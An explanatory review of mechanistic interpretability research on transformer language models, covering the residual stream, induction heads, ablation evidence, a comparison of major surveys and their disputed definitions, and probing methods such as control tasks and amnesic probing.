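# Mechanistic interpretability surveys of Transformer-based language models: what they cover and where researchers disagree

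## What a transformer computes and what reverse-engineering it means

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal activity and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers often compare this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used that comparison in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, where they set out to do for language models what an earlier project had attempted for image recognition. The research is needed because nobody writes the algorithm inside a network. Developers choose the architecture and training procedure, but training finds the weights, so the network may work very well without anyone knowing how.

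Nearly all mechanistic interpretability work on language models concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have published long surveys of this work. They disagree about which studies count as "mechanistic" and how much an explanation has to prove, but they describe the transformer in much the same way, largely using terms from Elhage and colleagues.

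### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("Dursley" can be split into "D", "urs" and "ley"), and estimates how likely each token in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each input token. This vector may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

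The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block (much of the literature calls the feed-forward block an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Both blocks add their results to the vector and leave in place what was already there. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for one token at layer l as

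h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the token's vector, a the output of the attention block and f the output of the feed-forward block. Researchers call the running vector h the residual stream. If one substitutes the equation into itself layer after layer, the stream at any depth turns out to be the original token vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added, so a late layer can read what an early layer wrote without the layers in between having to pass it along.

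Elhage and colleagues compute the connection between two components by multiplying the matrix with which the earlier one writes to the residual stream by the matrix with which the later one reads from it. They call the product "virtual weights", and it can be computed however many layers apart the components are. But the stream has limited space. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to it outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads mostly erase what earlier layers wrote, which would free up space.

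Attention blocks are where information moves from one token's stream to another's. Each block contains a number of attention heads that run side by side, and their outputs add up. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and a softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, applies an output matrix and adds the result to the current token's stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, merge the value and output matrices into a single matrix W_OV, which gives a compact form for a head's output at position i:

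head(i) = Σ A(i,j) · x(j) · W_OV, summing over positions j up to i

Here x(j) is the stream at position j and A(i,j) is the attention weight. The weights depend only on queries and keys (QK) and determine which tokens the head draws on, while the output-value matrix (OV) determines what information it takes from them. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one records the attention weights and holds them fixed, the rest of an attention-only model is a linear function of its input tokens, which makes it easy to analyze mathematically. Explaining where the weights come from is harder. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still describes a lack of tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token.

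Feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time. A block multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it, typically to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings it back to the original size:

f = W2 · σ(W1 · x + b1) + b2

The entries after the nonlinear step are the neurons. Each neuron can be thought of as a rule, where its weights in W1 describe a pattern that activates it and its weights in W2 determine what it then adds to the stream. Feed-forward layers process information within a position, while attention layers move and process it between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

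To make the prediction, the model multiplies the last token's final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which produces one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum and the multiplication is linear, the logits are also a sum, which Ferrando and colleagues write with one term for the original token vector, one for each attention head and one for each feed-forward block. A researcher can therefore measure how much a single head directly added to the score for "urs". This sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block. Researchers usually treat the scaling factor as a constant for a given input, but this is less reliable when they change activations.

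### Features, circuits and universality

Knowing all of these multiplications is not enough to understand the model, just as having a printout of machine code is not enough to understand a program. The field still takes its units of explanation from *Zoom In*, in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. They claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they called universality. They labelled these claims speculative and deliberately made them strong. They modelled the claims on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

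Their best-known features are curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges at one orientation. When the researchers rotated an image, one curve neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also set a curve detector's weights by hand, using their understanding of the circuit, and got much the same behaviour. For language models, Rai and colleagues define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model encodes in its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. For the token "dog", these might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a feature predict the presence of a concept and affect it, so that turning the feature up or down changes the model's behaviour.

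A circuit is a part of the model's computational graph that carries out some behaviour. Olah and colleagues defined the nodes of that graph as features and the edges as weights. Later researchers widened the definition, and the nodes are now often whole attention heads or feed-forward blocks. Universality, the idea that the same circuits turn up in different models, matters because much of the detailed work uses small models. If it holds, that work carries over to large models, but otherwise researchers have to start again with each model. Barez and colleagues separate a weak version, in which models converge on the same algorithms, from a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge.

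A single neuron does not always correspond to a single feature, because some neurons respond to several different things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and explained why they make a network harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them represents 25 connections between meanings.

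Much of the field's method relies on two hypotheses about how models represent features. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons. Researchers can then measure how strongly the concept is present by projecting the activations onto that direction, and influence the model by adding or removing it. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all concepts, while the weak form covers only some. The superposition hypothesis holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones, which a model could use if it tolerated a little interference. Each neuron would then take part in many features and look polysemantic. Researchers still dispute how far either hypothesis holds in large language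 models.

### The induction circuit

The standard worked example comes from Elhage and colleagues, who trained transformers with only attention blocks and at most two layers. In the sequence A B C A B, where the letters stand for any tokens, the natural guess for the next token is C, because C followed B the last time.

A one-layer model has no general way to do this. Its keys come straight from the tokens, so the key at C contains nothing about the B before it. Instead, the model learns many rules in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the probability of some next token. Elhage and colleagues could read these rules off the weights, including some that are mistakes. For example, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its QK part links "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV part links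 "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither part links "in" to "mind" or "at" to "bay".

With two layers, heads can build on each other. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about that token forward. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, B, but its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote. So the head compares "B" with the *predecessor* of each earlier token:

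| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match with the query from the final B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (no earlier token) | no |
| 2 | B | "A came before" | no |
| 3 | C | "B came before" | yes |
| 4 | A | "C came before" | no |
| 5 | B | "A came before" | no |

Only position 3 matches, so the induction head puts most of its attention there. Its OV matrix copies whatever token it attends to, which raises the logit for C, and the model predicts C. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special start token and adds almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement K-composition because one head's output goes into another head's keys.

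Elhage and colleagues tested this account of the two-layer model in two ways. First, they fed the model random tokens, repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics are useless on such input, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. Second, they examined the weights. The account requires a QK matrix that matches a token with itself and an OV matrix that copies a token to itself, and such matrices tend to have positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored at the positive extreme for both matrices. They acknowledge that positive eigenvalues don't strictly prove copying, but it would be an odd coincidence if the heads had them without copying.

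They later published a correction because a bug in one of their software libraries had hidden some of the connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit remains the simplest version of a slightly more complex mechanism. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed why it forms, at least for a minimal task and a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of these account for the appearance of the induction head. The time it takes to appear grows with the square of the context length.

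### Correlational and causal findings

An attention pattern that fits a proposed explanation is correlational evidence. It shows what happened inside the model during a prediction, but not whether the prediction depended on it. Probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, have the same limitation. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it.

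A causal finding requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes an activation and measures the effect on the output. The simplest kind is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average, or a value from another input. If ablating the induction head stops the model from predicting C, but ablating another head in the same layer does not, then the induction head helps cause that prediction.

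Barez and colleagues distinguish between circuits that are necessary for a behaviour and circuits that are sufficient for it. A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour alone, while everything outside it receives activations from a corrupted input. A sufficient circuit may not be necessary, because the model may have other routes to the same answer. The distinction between decoding and intervening also matters for safety. Barez and colleagues note that when a probe flags deceptive reasoning, researchers still need targeted interventions to find out whether it was a false alarm.

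### What happens in larger models

Large models also have many induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Across 34 transformers, the ability appeared suddenly in early training, at the same time as the induction heads.

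Feed-forward blocks make the weights of a larger model much harder to analyse, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour, checking whether heads attended and copied in the expected way on repeated random tokens. They acknowledged that this weakened their evidence. They rated it as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, and warned that something else might explain the pattern.

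*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) suggests that function-vector heads account for at least part of the in-context learning that earlier studies attributed to induction heads. The output of a function-vector head carries a compact encoding of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged a head's output over prompts with correct examples, inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the right answer recovered. In 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, ablating induction heads hurt the models' ability to learn a task from ten examples, as earlier studies had found. But heads that score high as one type tend to score fairly high as the other, so ablating induction heads can also remove function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top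 2% of function-vector heads and ablated only the remaining induction heads, the damage in models above a billion parameters was about the same as from ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still did serious damage.

An ablation gives causal evidence only about the heads removed, and the label on those heads can mislead. Researchers had also used "in-context learning" to name two different abilities. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in the larger models, though the margin shrank with scale. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split between measures in three further models, and a likely reason for it: the harm from ablating induction heads grows with a token's position in the text, while the harm from ablating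 function-vector heads largely levels off.

Even for plain copying, the effect of removing heads depends on the model and the number removed. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, but a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identifies three or four heads as necessary for synthetic induction in each of three models with about a billion active parameters. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating each model's five clearest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the capability. Large models seem to have many partly interchangeable heads, whereas the two-layer model had a single pair.

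Induction heads do somewhat different jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) presents evidence that some seemingly redundant induction heads match a long stretch of preceding text and others a short one. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy whole concepts spanning several tokens. The original induction circuit has no counterpart to the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

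This is mixed evidence for universality. The copying pattern recurs across models, roughly as the weak version predicts. But induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for learning from examples in the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt examined, and not in the larger ones, so a head's importance in a small model is a poor guide to its importance in a large one.

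## The main surveys and how each organises the field

Induction heads alone are the subject of many papers, and the field as a whole is far larger. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks, before most of the research on large language models had appeared. A newcomer does better to start from a survey, chosen according to what they want to do.

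The primer by Ferrando and colleagues suits readers who want to learn the techniques and the mathematics behind them. It uses one notation throughout and lists many mechanisms that researchers had found in language models by 2024. The review by Rai and colleagues is better for someone starting a project, because it sets out the steps of a study and the techniques that suit each step. Its first version appeared in July 2024 and its fourth by October 2025. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) explains at length why safety researchers took up the subject. It also discusses how the research could do harm, for instance by helping developers build more capable systems faster.

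*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is written for researchers looking for an unsolved problem to work on. Its contributors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which gives its list of problems some authority. However, Apollo Research combined their views into one text, and the contributors warn that none of them necessarily holds every view in it.

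*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is written for people who want to change what a model does. It tags over 200 papers by the methods each one used to find the relevant components and to alter them. The most up-to-date large survey is *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez and colleagues. It runs to about 180 pages, covers methods up to the middle of 2026 and comes with code notebooks that reproduce key findings. The surveys from 2022 and 2024 still explain the basic ideas well, but anyone using them to learn the current state of a method should also check the survey by Barez and colleagues.

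Other surveys are narrower. Shu and colleagues (2025) cover sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Sajjad and colleagues (2022) cover the study of individual neurons, and Belinkov (2022) covers probing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) is for readers interested in linguistics and reviews the evidence on how models handle grammar and meaning.

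### By network part, technique and stage of training

The easiest way to compare the surveys is to follow one study through all of them. In 2022, Wang and colleagues examined how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, predicts "Mary" as the next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and traced the answer to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

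Räuker and colleagues sort research by the part of the network it explains: weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. Within each part, they distinguish between methods used during training, which make the network easier to interpret, and methods used afterwards. The IOI study would go under subnetworks, in a section on circuits. But its circuit consists of attention heads, and the chapter on representations discusses attention, so a reader would have to look in both places. Räuker and colleagues admit that their scheme sometimes divides related methods, but argue that an engineer usually cares more about how a technique operates on the network than about when it is used.

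The scheme is good at showing what can go wrong with each part. Some neurons, for example, contribute nothing that the network needs, so explaining them may not help explain the network. Räuker and colleagues were harsher than most later surveyors, calling the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive". They complained that researchers mistook hypotheses for conclusions and highlighted their best cases.

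Ferrando and colleagues organise their primer by technique. One half covers ways to locate the inputs or components responsible for a prediction, and the other covers ways to decode the information in a representation. The first half discusses the IOI study separately under the logit difference (how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John"), replacing an activation with an average, patching a single path between components, and circuit analysis. This arrangement makes it easier to compare techniques. For instance, the passage on averages is next to the alternatives of inserting zeros or noise, with a warning that zeros and noise can push a model into states it would not normally reach. But a reader who knew the study only from these passages would struggle to say what Wang and colleagues did first, or why.

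Bereska and Gavves also group methods by technique, as either observation or intervention. They then sort the research by stage: designing a network to be interpretable, watching structures form during training, and analysing the finished model. Work by Olsson and colleagues on induction heads falls under training because they watched the heads form. The IOI study falls under the analysis of finished models, with the label "Large Models – Narrow Behavior". The counterpart label, "Toy Models – Comprehensive Analysis", covers small networks trained on a single task such as modular addition.

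Those two labels describe a trade-off that is hard to see in the other surveys. As of 2024, researchers could explain either most of a tiny model or one small behaviour of a larger one, such as GPT-2 Small, which was large only compared with toy models.

### By research task: the roadmap of Rai and colleagues

Rai and colleagues call both of those 2024 surveys technique-centric and their own task-centric, where a "task" is a research question. Their roadmap divides the field by whether a researcher wants to study features, circuits or universality, which are the subjects of the claims Olah and colleagues made in 2020.

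A feature study can be targeted or open-ended. In a targeted study, the researcher already has a feature in mind, such as "this text is Python code", and tests whether a certain layer or neuron encodes it, usually by training a probe. This approach only finds features somebody thought to look for. In an open-ended study, the researcher looks for all the features in a representation. The researcher first produces something to examine, such as the texts that most strongly activate each neuron or SAE feature. Then a person or another language model looks for a rule that covers those texts and names the feature.

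Circuit studies also come in two kinds, since a researcher may want to explain a behaviour or a component. The IOI study explains a behaviour, and Rai and colleagues use it as their worked example. They break such a study into five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a dataset that shows it.
2. Define the computational graph, for example with attention heads as nodes.
3. Find the nodes and connections that matter.
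4. Work out what each of them does.
5. Evaluate the result.

Explaining a component, such as an attention head, means finding out what it does in general. The two kinds overlap at the fourth step but need different evidence. Wang and colleagues concluded that some heads copy names to the end of the sentence. That may be a good account of those heads in IOI sentences, but the heads might do something else in other text. To establish what a head does in general, a researcher would have to repeat the interpretation on many tasks.

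A universality study might compare models that differ in size, training data, architecture or random starting weights, or it might compare two tasks in the same model. In 2023, Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks by checking whether the components of the IOI circuit also help with a task about coloured objects. The original IOI study and this follow-up therefore belong to different branches of the roadmap. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* includes the IOI circuit mainly for the follow-up's evidence that models reuse parts of a circuit in tasks with a similar structure.

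Of all the arrangements, this one gives beginners the most practical guidance, but it has limitations. Rai and colleagues advise choosing a behaviour at which the model is already accurate, because poor performance suggests that there may be no well-defined mechanism to find. This is sensible for a first project, but it steers people away from rare failures and odd mistakes, which are often what a developer most wants to explain. Learning dynamics, the study of how mechanisms form during training, has no branch of its own and appears only among the findings. Rai and colleagues also assume that features and circuits are the right units to look for.

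### By open problem, intervention and safety

Sharkey and colleagues divide their survey into problems with methods, problems with applications, and social and philosophical problems. One of the first problems they raise is which units to split a network into. Attention heads can be polysemantic, just as neurons can, so they may be the wrong units. Rai and colleagues treat the IOI study as a model of how to do the work, but this concern leaves its 26 nodes open to doubt.

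Sharkey and colleagues also describe two research directions that closely match the open-ended and targeted studies in the roadmap. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart and ask what each piece does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept and look for the pieces that represent it. Sharkey and colleagues argue that reverse engineering is necessary because a model may not use human concepts at all. Their example is a small transformer that learned to do modular addition with Fourier transforms, a method that researchers would not have thought to probe for and understood only in retrospect.

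Since the survey is a list of what remains unsolved, it is a poor place to find out which results are secure.

Zhang and colleagues organise the field as a pipeline in which researchers locate the components behind a behaviour, steer the model by manipulating them, and so improve its alignment, capability or efficiency. They first catalogue "interpretable objects", including the residual stream, attention heads, neurons and SAE features, and then specify which of these each method applies to. The IOI study, in which Wang and colleagues tried to explain GPT-2 Small but not to improve it, would belong only to the locating stage, with attention heads as its objects.

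According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier reviews mostly treat the field as an observational science. This is a little unfair to Rai and colleagues, who cover steering and editing a model's knowledge, but none of the earlier surveys is organised around changing the model. The pipeline makes it easy to see which discoveries researchers have put to use, but it can obscure whether the explanations behind them were right. Barez and colleagues point out that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour establishes much less than identifying the mechanism behind it. A researcher could steer a model successfully with a mistaken idea of why the steering works.

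Barez and colleagues organise their survey around whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They think many earlier studies assumed that it does, and that this assumption is largely untested. For each method, they discuss what it assumes about the model's internals, what claims it can support and how strong those claims are. They also ask whether one could do the same safety task just as well without interpretability. From this they develop a framework for evaluating claims and a comparison of six research orientations.

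The IOI circuit has little direct safety value, because knowing how GPT-2 Small arrives at "Mary" does not let anyone detect deception or remove a dangerous ability. Any safety benefit from the study has come indirectly, through techniques that others have used since. Much of the later work on circuits builds on the study, so judging it only by safety value could understate its importance. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this limit by also defending scientific curiosity as a reason to do the research.

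| Survey | Date | Organising idea | Definition used | Left out or brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues | July 2022 | Part of the network; during or after training | "Inner" interpretability: methods for understanding internal structures and representations | Black-box methods, adversarial methods, input attribution |
| Bereska and Gavves | April 2024 | Observation or intervention; stage at which researchers interpret the model | Reverse engineering that aims to specify the whole computation, with safety as a strong motive | Behavioural and input-attribution methods, except as a contrast |
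| Ferrando and colleagues | 2024 | Technique: locating behaviour or decoding information | Reverse engineering into human-understandable algorithms, as one subfield among those covered | Applications |
| Rai and colleagues | July 2024; fourth version October 2025 | Research task: features, circuits, universality | Any work that describes a model's internals | Explanations from inputs and outputs alone |
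| Sharkey and colleagues | January 2025 | Open problems | Work on the mechanisms by which networks generalise | Attribution methods for single decisions |
| Zhang and colleagues | January 2026 | Locate, steer, improve | Breaking computations down into understandable components and causal mechanisms | No section of its own on testing explanations |
| Barez and colleagues | 2026 | Does understanding make models safer? | Engagement with internals plus causal claims | Causal abstraction, input attribution, concept-based models, behavioural evaluation |

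These surveys define some common terms differently. Rai and colleagues say that a feature must be interpretable to humans, while Bereska and Gavves define it as a unit of representation that cannot be broken down further, whether or not a person could understand it. "Intervention" usually refers to an experiment, but Zhang and colleagues use the word for steering a model towards a different output, and count the search for causes as diagnosis.

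### Which research counts as mechanistic

The surveys disagree most about the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that researchers use it in four ways:

- In the narrow technical sense, it applies to research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, at the level of its intermediate representations.
- In the broad technical sense, it applies to any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations and weights.
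- In the narrow cultural sense, it applies to whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces.
- In the broad cultural sense, it applies to all interpretability research, especially on language models.

The cultural senses of "mechanistic" describe real usage. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field. Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a paper on editing facts in language models, but he counted the paper itself, which used activation patching to do the editing, as non-mechanistic.

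Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to the term's history. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's decision. The distinction was useful in computer vision, where saliency maps dominated interpretability and circuits were new. But from 2021 Olah and others turned to language models, whose internals researchers had already been studying for years, so the term came to identify a group of people rather than a method. That group later even adopted gradient-based attribution, which is closely related to saliency maps.

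Some researchers have tried to restore a strict meaning of "mechanistic interpretability". One proposal requires an explanation to trace a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most of the field's early work. The account of induction heads would not qualify, because it does not explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern or how attending to the right token leads the model to predict it.

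Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions that its explanations must meet. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), spells out the conditions. An explanation must be about the network itself rather than, for example, the method for sampling its outputs. It must make testable predictions and refer to entities that really exist in the model. It must also trace a step-by-step causal chain, so a correlation or a general law is not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that research outside this definition can still be useful.

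Barez and colleagues use a less demanding definition, which requires only that the analysis engage with the model's internals and use interventions to establish cause and effect. Rai and colleagues choose the broad technical definition, under which describing the internals is enough.

Researchers differ on whether probing alone counts as mechanistic interpretability. Suppose a researcher trains a probe that accurately detects whether the input is in French, and publishes only that result. Rai and colleagues count this as mechanistic interpretability, specifically a targeted feature study, although they caution that it shows only a correlation. Barez and colleagues would say that it meets their first criterion but not their second. They would call it mechanistic if the researcher also changed the activations along the direction the probe found and showed that this changed the model's behaviour.

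Bereska and Gavves class probing as concept-based interpretability, which they treat as related to the mechanistic approach but separate from it. Sharkey and colleagues also call probing concept-based, but they count concept-based interpretability as one of the two main branches of mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi designed their definition of mechanistic interpretability partly to exclude concept-based work. Under the narrow cultural definition, classifying the French probe requires knowing who trained it.

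The surveys' contents differ much less than their definitions do. Bereska and Gavves discuss probes among their methods anyway. Barez and colleagues give probing classifiers a seven-part section, because descriptive methods often supply the targets for later interventions. They also include a chapter on tracing behaviour back to training data, though they admit that this does not meet their criteria. They consider causal abstraction, which tests whether a network's computation matches a simpler causal model, "arguably mechanistic", but treat it only briefly because it needs its own theoretical framework. Bereska and Gavves cover it further in a short section, as do Ferrando and colleagues.

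A survey's definition of mechanistic interpretability is therefore a better guide to how much it will conclude from a method than to whether it covers that method. The broad definition is more practical for finding relevant papers, since a probing result can be useful whether or not it counts as mechanistic interpretability. The causal criterion is better for judging what a paper has shown, but a strict reading would exclude the analysis by Elhage and colleagues, who worked out what one-layer models do by multiplying weight matrices, without intervening on anything. Barez and colleagues presumably do not intend to exclude that analysis.

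### Earlier research and the charge of rediscovery

An older community of researchers in natural language processing was publishing analyses of the linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016, and from 2018 it had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected complaints from these researchers that mechanistic papers ignored their work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, one of the workshop's founders, wrote in 2023 that an important new paper on controlling models through their representations had failed to engage with about five years of research on the subject.

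The examples largely support the complaint. Researchers had linked individual neurons to sentiment by 2017 and were learning sparse codes for language representations by 2018, several years before SAEs became popular. Steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, derive partly from the word-vector arithmetic of 2013. Earlier researchers had also found problems with their methods. Without proper controls, for instance, many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many criticisms of probing also apply to SAEs, including the lack of causal grounding. Researchers who don't know a method's history may therefore repeat earlier mistakes as well as fail to credit earlier work.

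Some of the work was new, however. Earlier research had described individual attention heads that behave predictably, while the account of induction heads explained how two heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with much of the field's current popularity.

The separation came from how research was published and how beginners were taught. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic research appeared on blogs, internet forums and chat servers, and some people in the AI safety community opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many academics did not know the work existed. Beginners learned from guides whose reading lists often started with work from 2021 or 2022.

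The surveys deal with this dispute in different ways. Räuker and colleagues wrote before most of it and largely avoided it, because they organise methods by part of the network, which puts old and new methods side by side. Sharkey and colleagues note that people use the term inconsistently, then stipulate a technical meaning. They present mechanistic work as the latest of three threads in interpretability, after models that are interpretable by design and methods that explain single decisions. Rai and colleagues report the complaints and urge the field to draw more on related research outside it. Their broad definition is appealing partly because it includes the older studies.

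Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, go furthest back, starting their history decades before the word "mechanistic" came into use. They begin with Minsky and Papert's 1969 work on what simple networks can and cannot compute, and Hinton's 1986 work on how networks spread a concept over many units. They connect SAEs to research on sparse coding from the 1990s. They also compare the search for circuits in language models with attempts in the same decade to extract simple rule-based machines from recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads text one word at a time. They consider much of this earlier research part of the history of mechanistic interpretability.

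## Reading one internal state: probes, vocabulary projection and text decoders

A researcher can start with a single internal state, meaning the activation vector at one layer and one token. Probes test the vector for a property the researcher names in advance, vocabulary projection converts it into a ranking of tokens, and text decoders describe it in sentences. These descriptions are the most informative of the three outputs but also the hardest to check.

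### Probing for a chosen property

The targeted feature study in the roadmap of Rai and colleagues is the most straightforward place to begin. Suppose the hypothesis is that layer 6 of some model encodes whether a text is French. The researcher collects passages, labels each one as French or not, runs them through the model and saves the layer-6 vector at, say, the last token. Most of the saved vectors go into training a probe and the rest serve to test it. The usual probe is linear:

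ŷ = g(W · h + b)

Here h is the saved vector, and g turns the score computed from it into a probability. Training finds W and b but does not change the language model's weights. The data need the most care, because if the French passages all come from newspapers and the others from web forums, a probe that has learned to recognise newspapers instead of French will score very well.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) probed seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters for more than 100 features. They used sparse probes, which can draw on only k of the neurons in a layer. With k = 1, the probe finds the single neuron that best predicts the feature, and raising k shows how widely the feature is spread across neurons. In early layers, many features needed a combination of neurons that also helped represent other features, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.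 Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context.

A single accuracy figure can hide what such a neuron responds to. Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 test passages are French, and a neuron fires on 200 passages, of which 196 are French. When it fires, the passage is French 98% of the time (its precision), but it fires on only about 20% of the French passages (its recall). The neuron probably responds to something narrower than French, such as legal French or certain word endings. High recall with low precision would suggest a neuron for something broader, perhaps Romance languages, or a polysemantic neuron. It would be a mistake to call either one "the French neuron", so it helps to read the passages on which a neuron fires before naming it.

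### What a successful probe leaves open

An accurate probe may detect information that no later layer uses. It may also rely on a correlated property. For example, word frequency is related to part of speech, so a probe for part of speech can do fairly well using frequency alone. A powerful enough probe may even compute the answer itself from information that the model never combines.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to catch probes that do too much of the work. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always belong to category 7, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model has no reason to encode them, so any success reflects the probe's own ability to memorise. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

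selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe scores 94% on parts of speech and 70% on the control task, while a probe with an extra hidden layer scores 95% and 91%. The larger probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is only 4 points instead of 24, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model. Voita and Titov (2020) use a measure that treats a property as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, since the model may encode the property in a form that this kind of probe can't extract.

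To find out whether the model uses the property, the researcher has to intervene. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues described in 2021, this means deleting the direction w that the probe found:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

The new vector h′ has no component along w, so the probe can no longer tell French from other languages. If the model then gets worse at continuing French text, and deleting a random direction does little harm, it probably used the information. A new probe can often find the property again in another direction, so researchers repeat the deletion until probes fail, which can also damage other concepts. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may have another copy of the information or another way to reach the answer.

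The opposite test adds the property by taking the component along w from a run on French text and inserting it into a run on English text. This is a narrow form of activation patching. If the model starts to predict French words, the direction carries information that affects the model's output.

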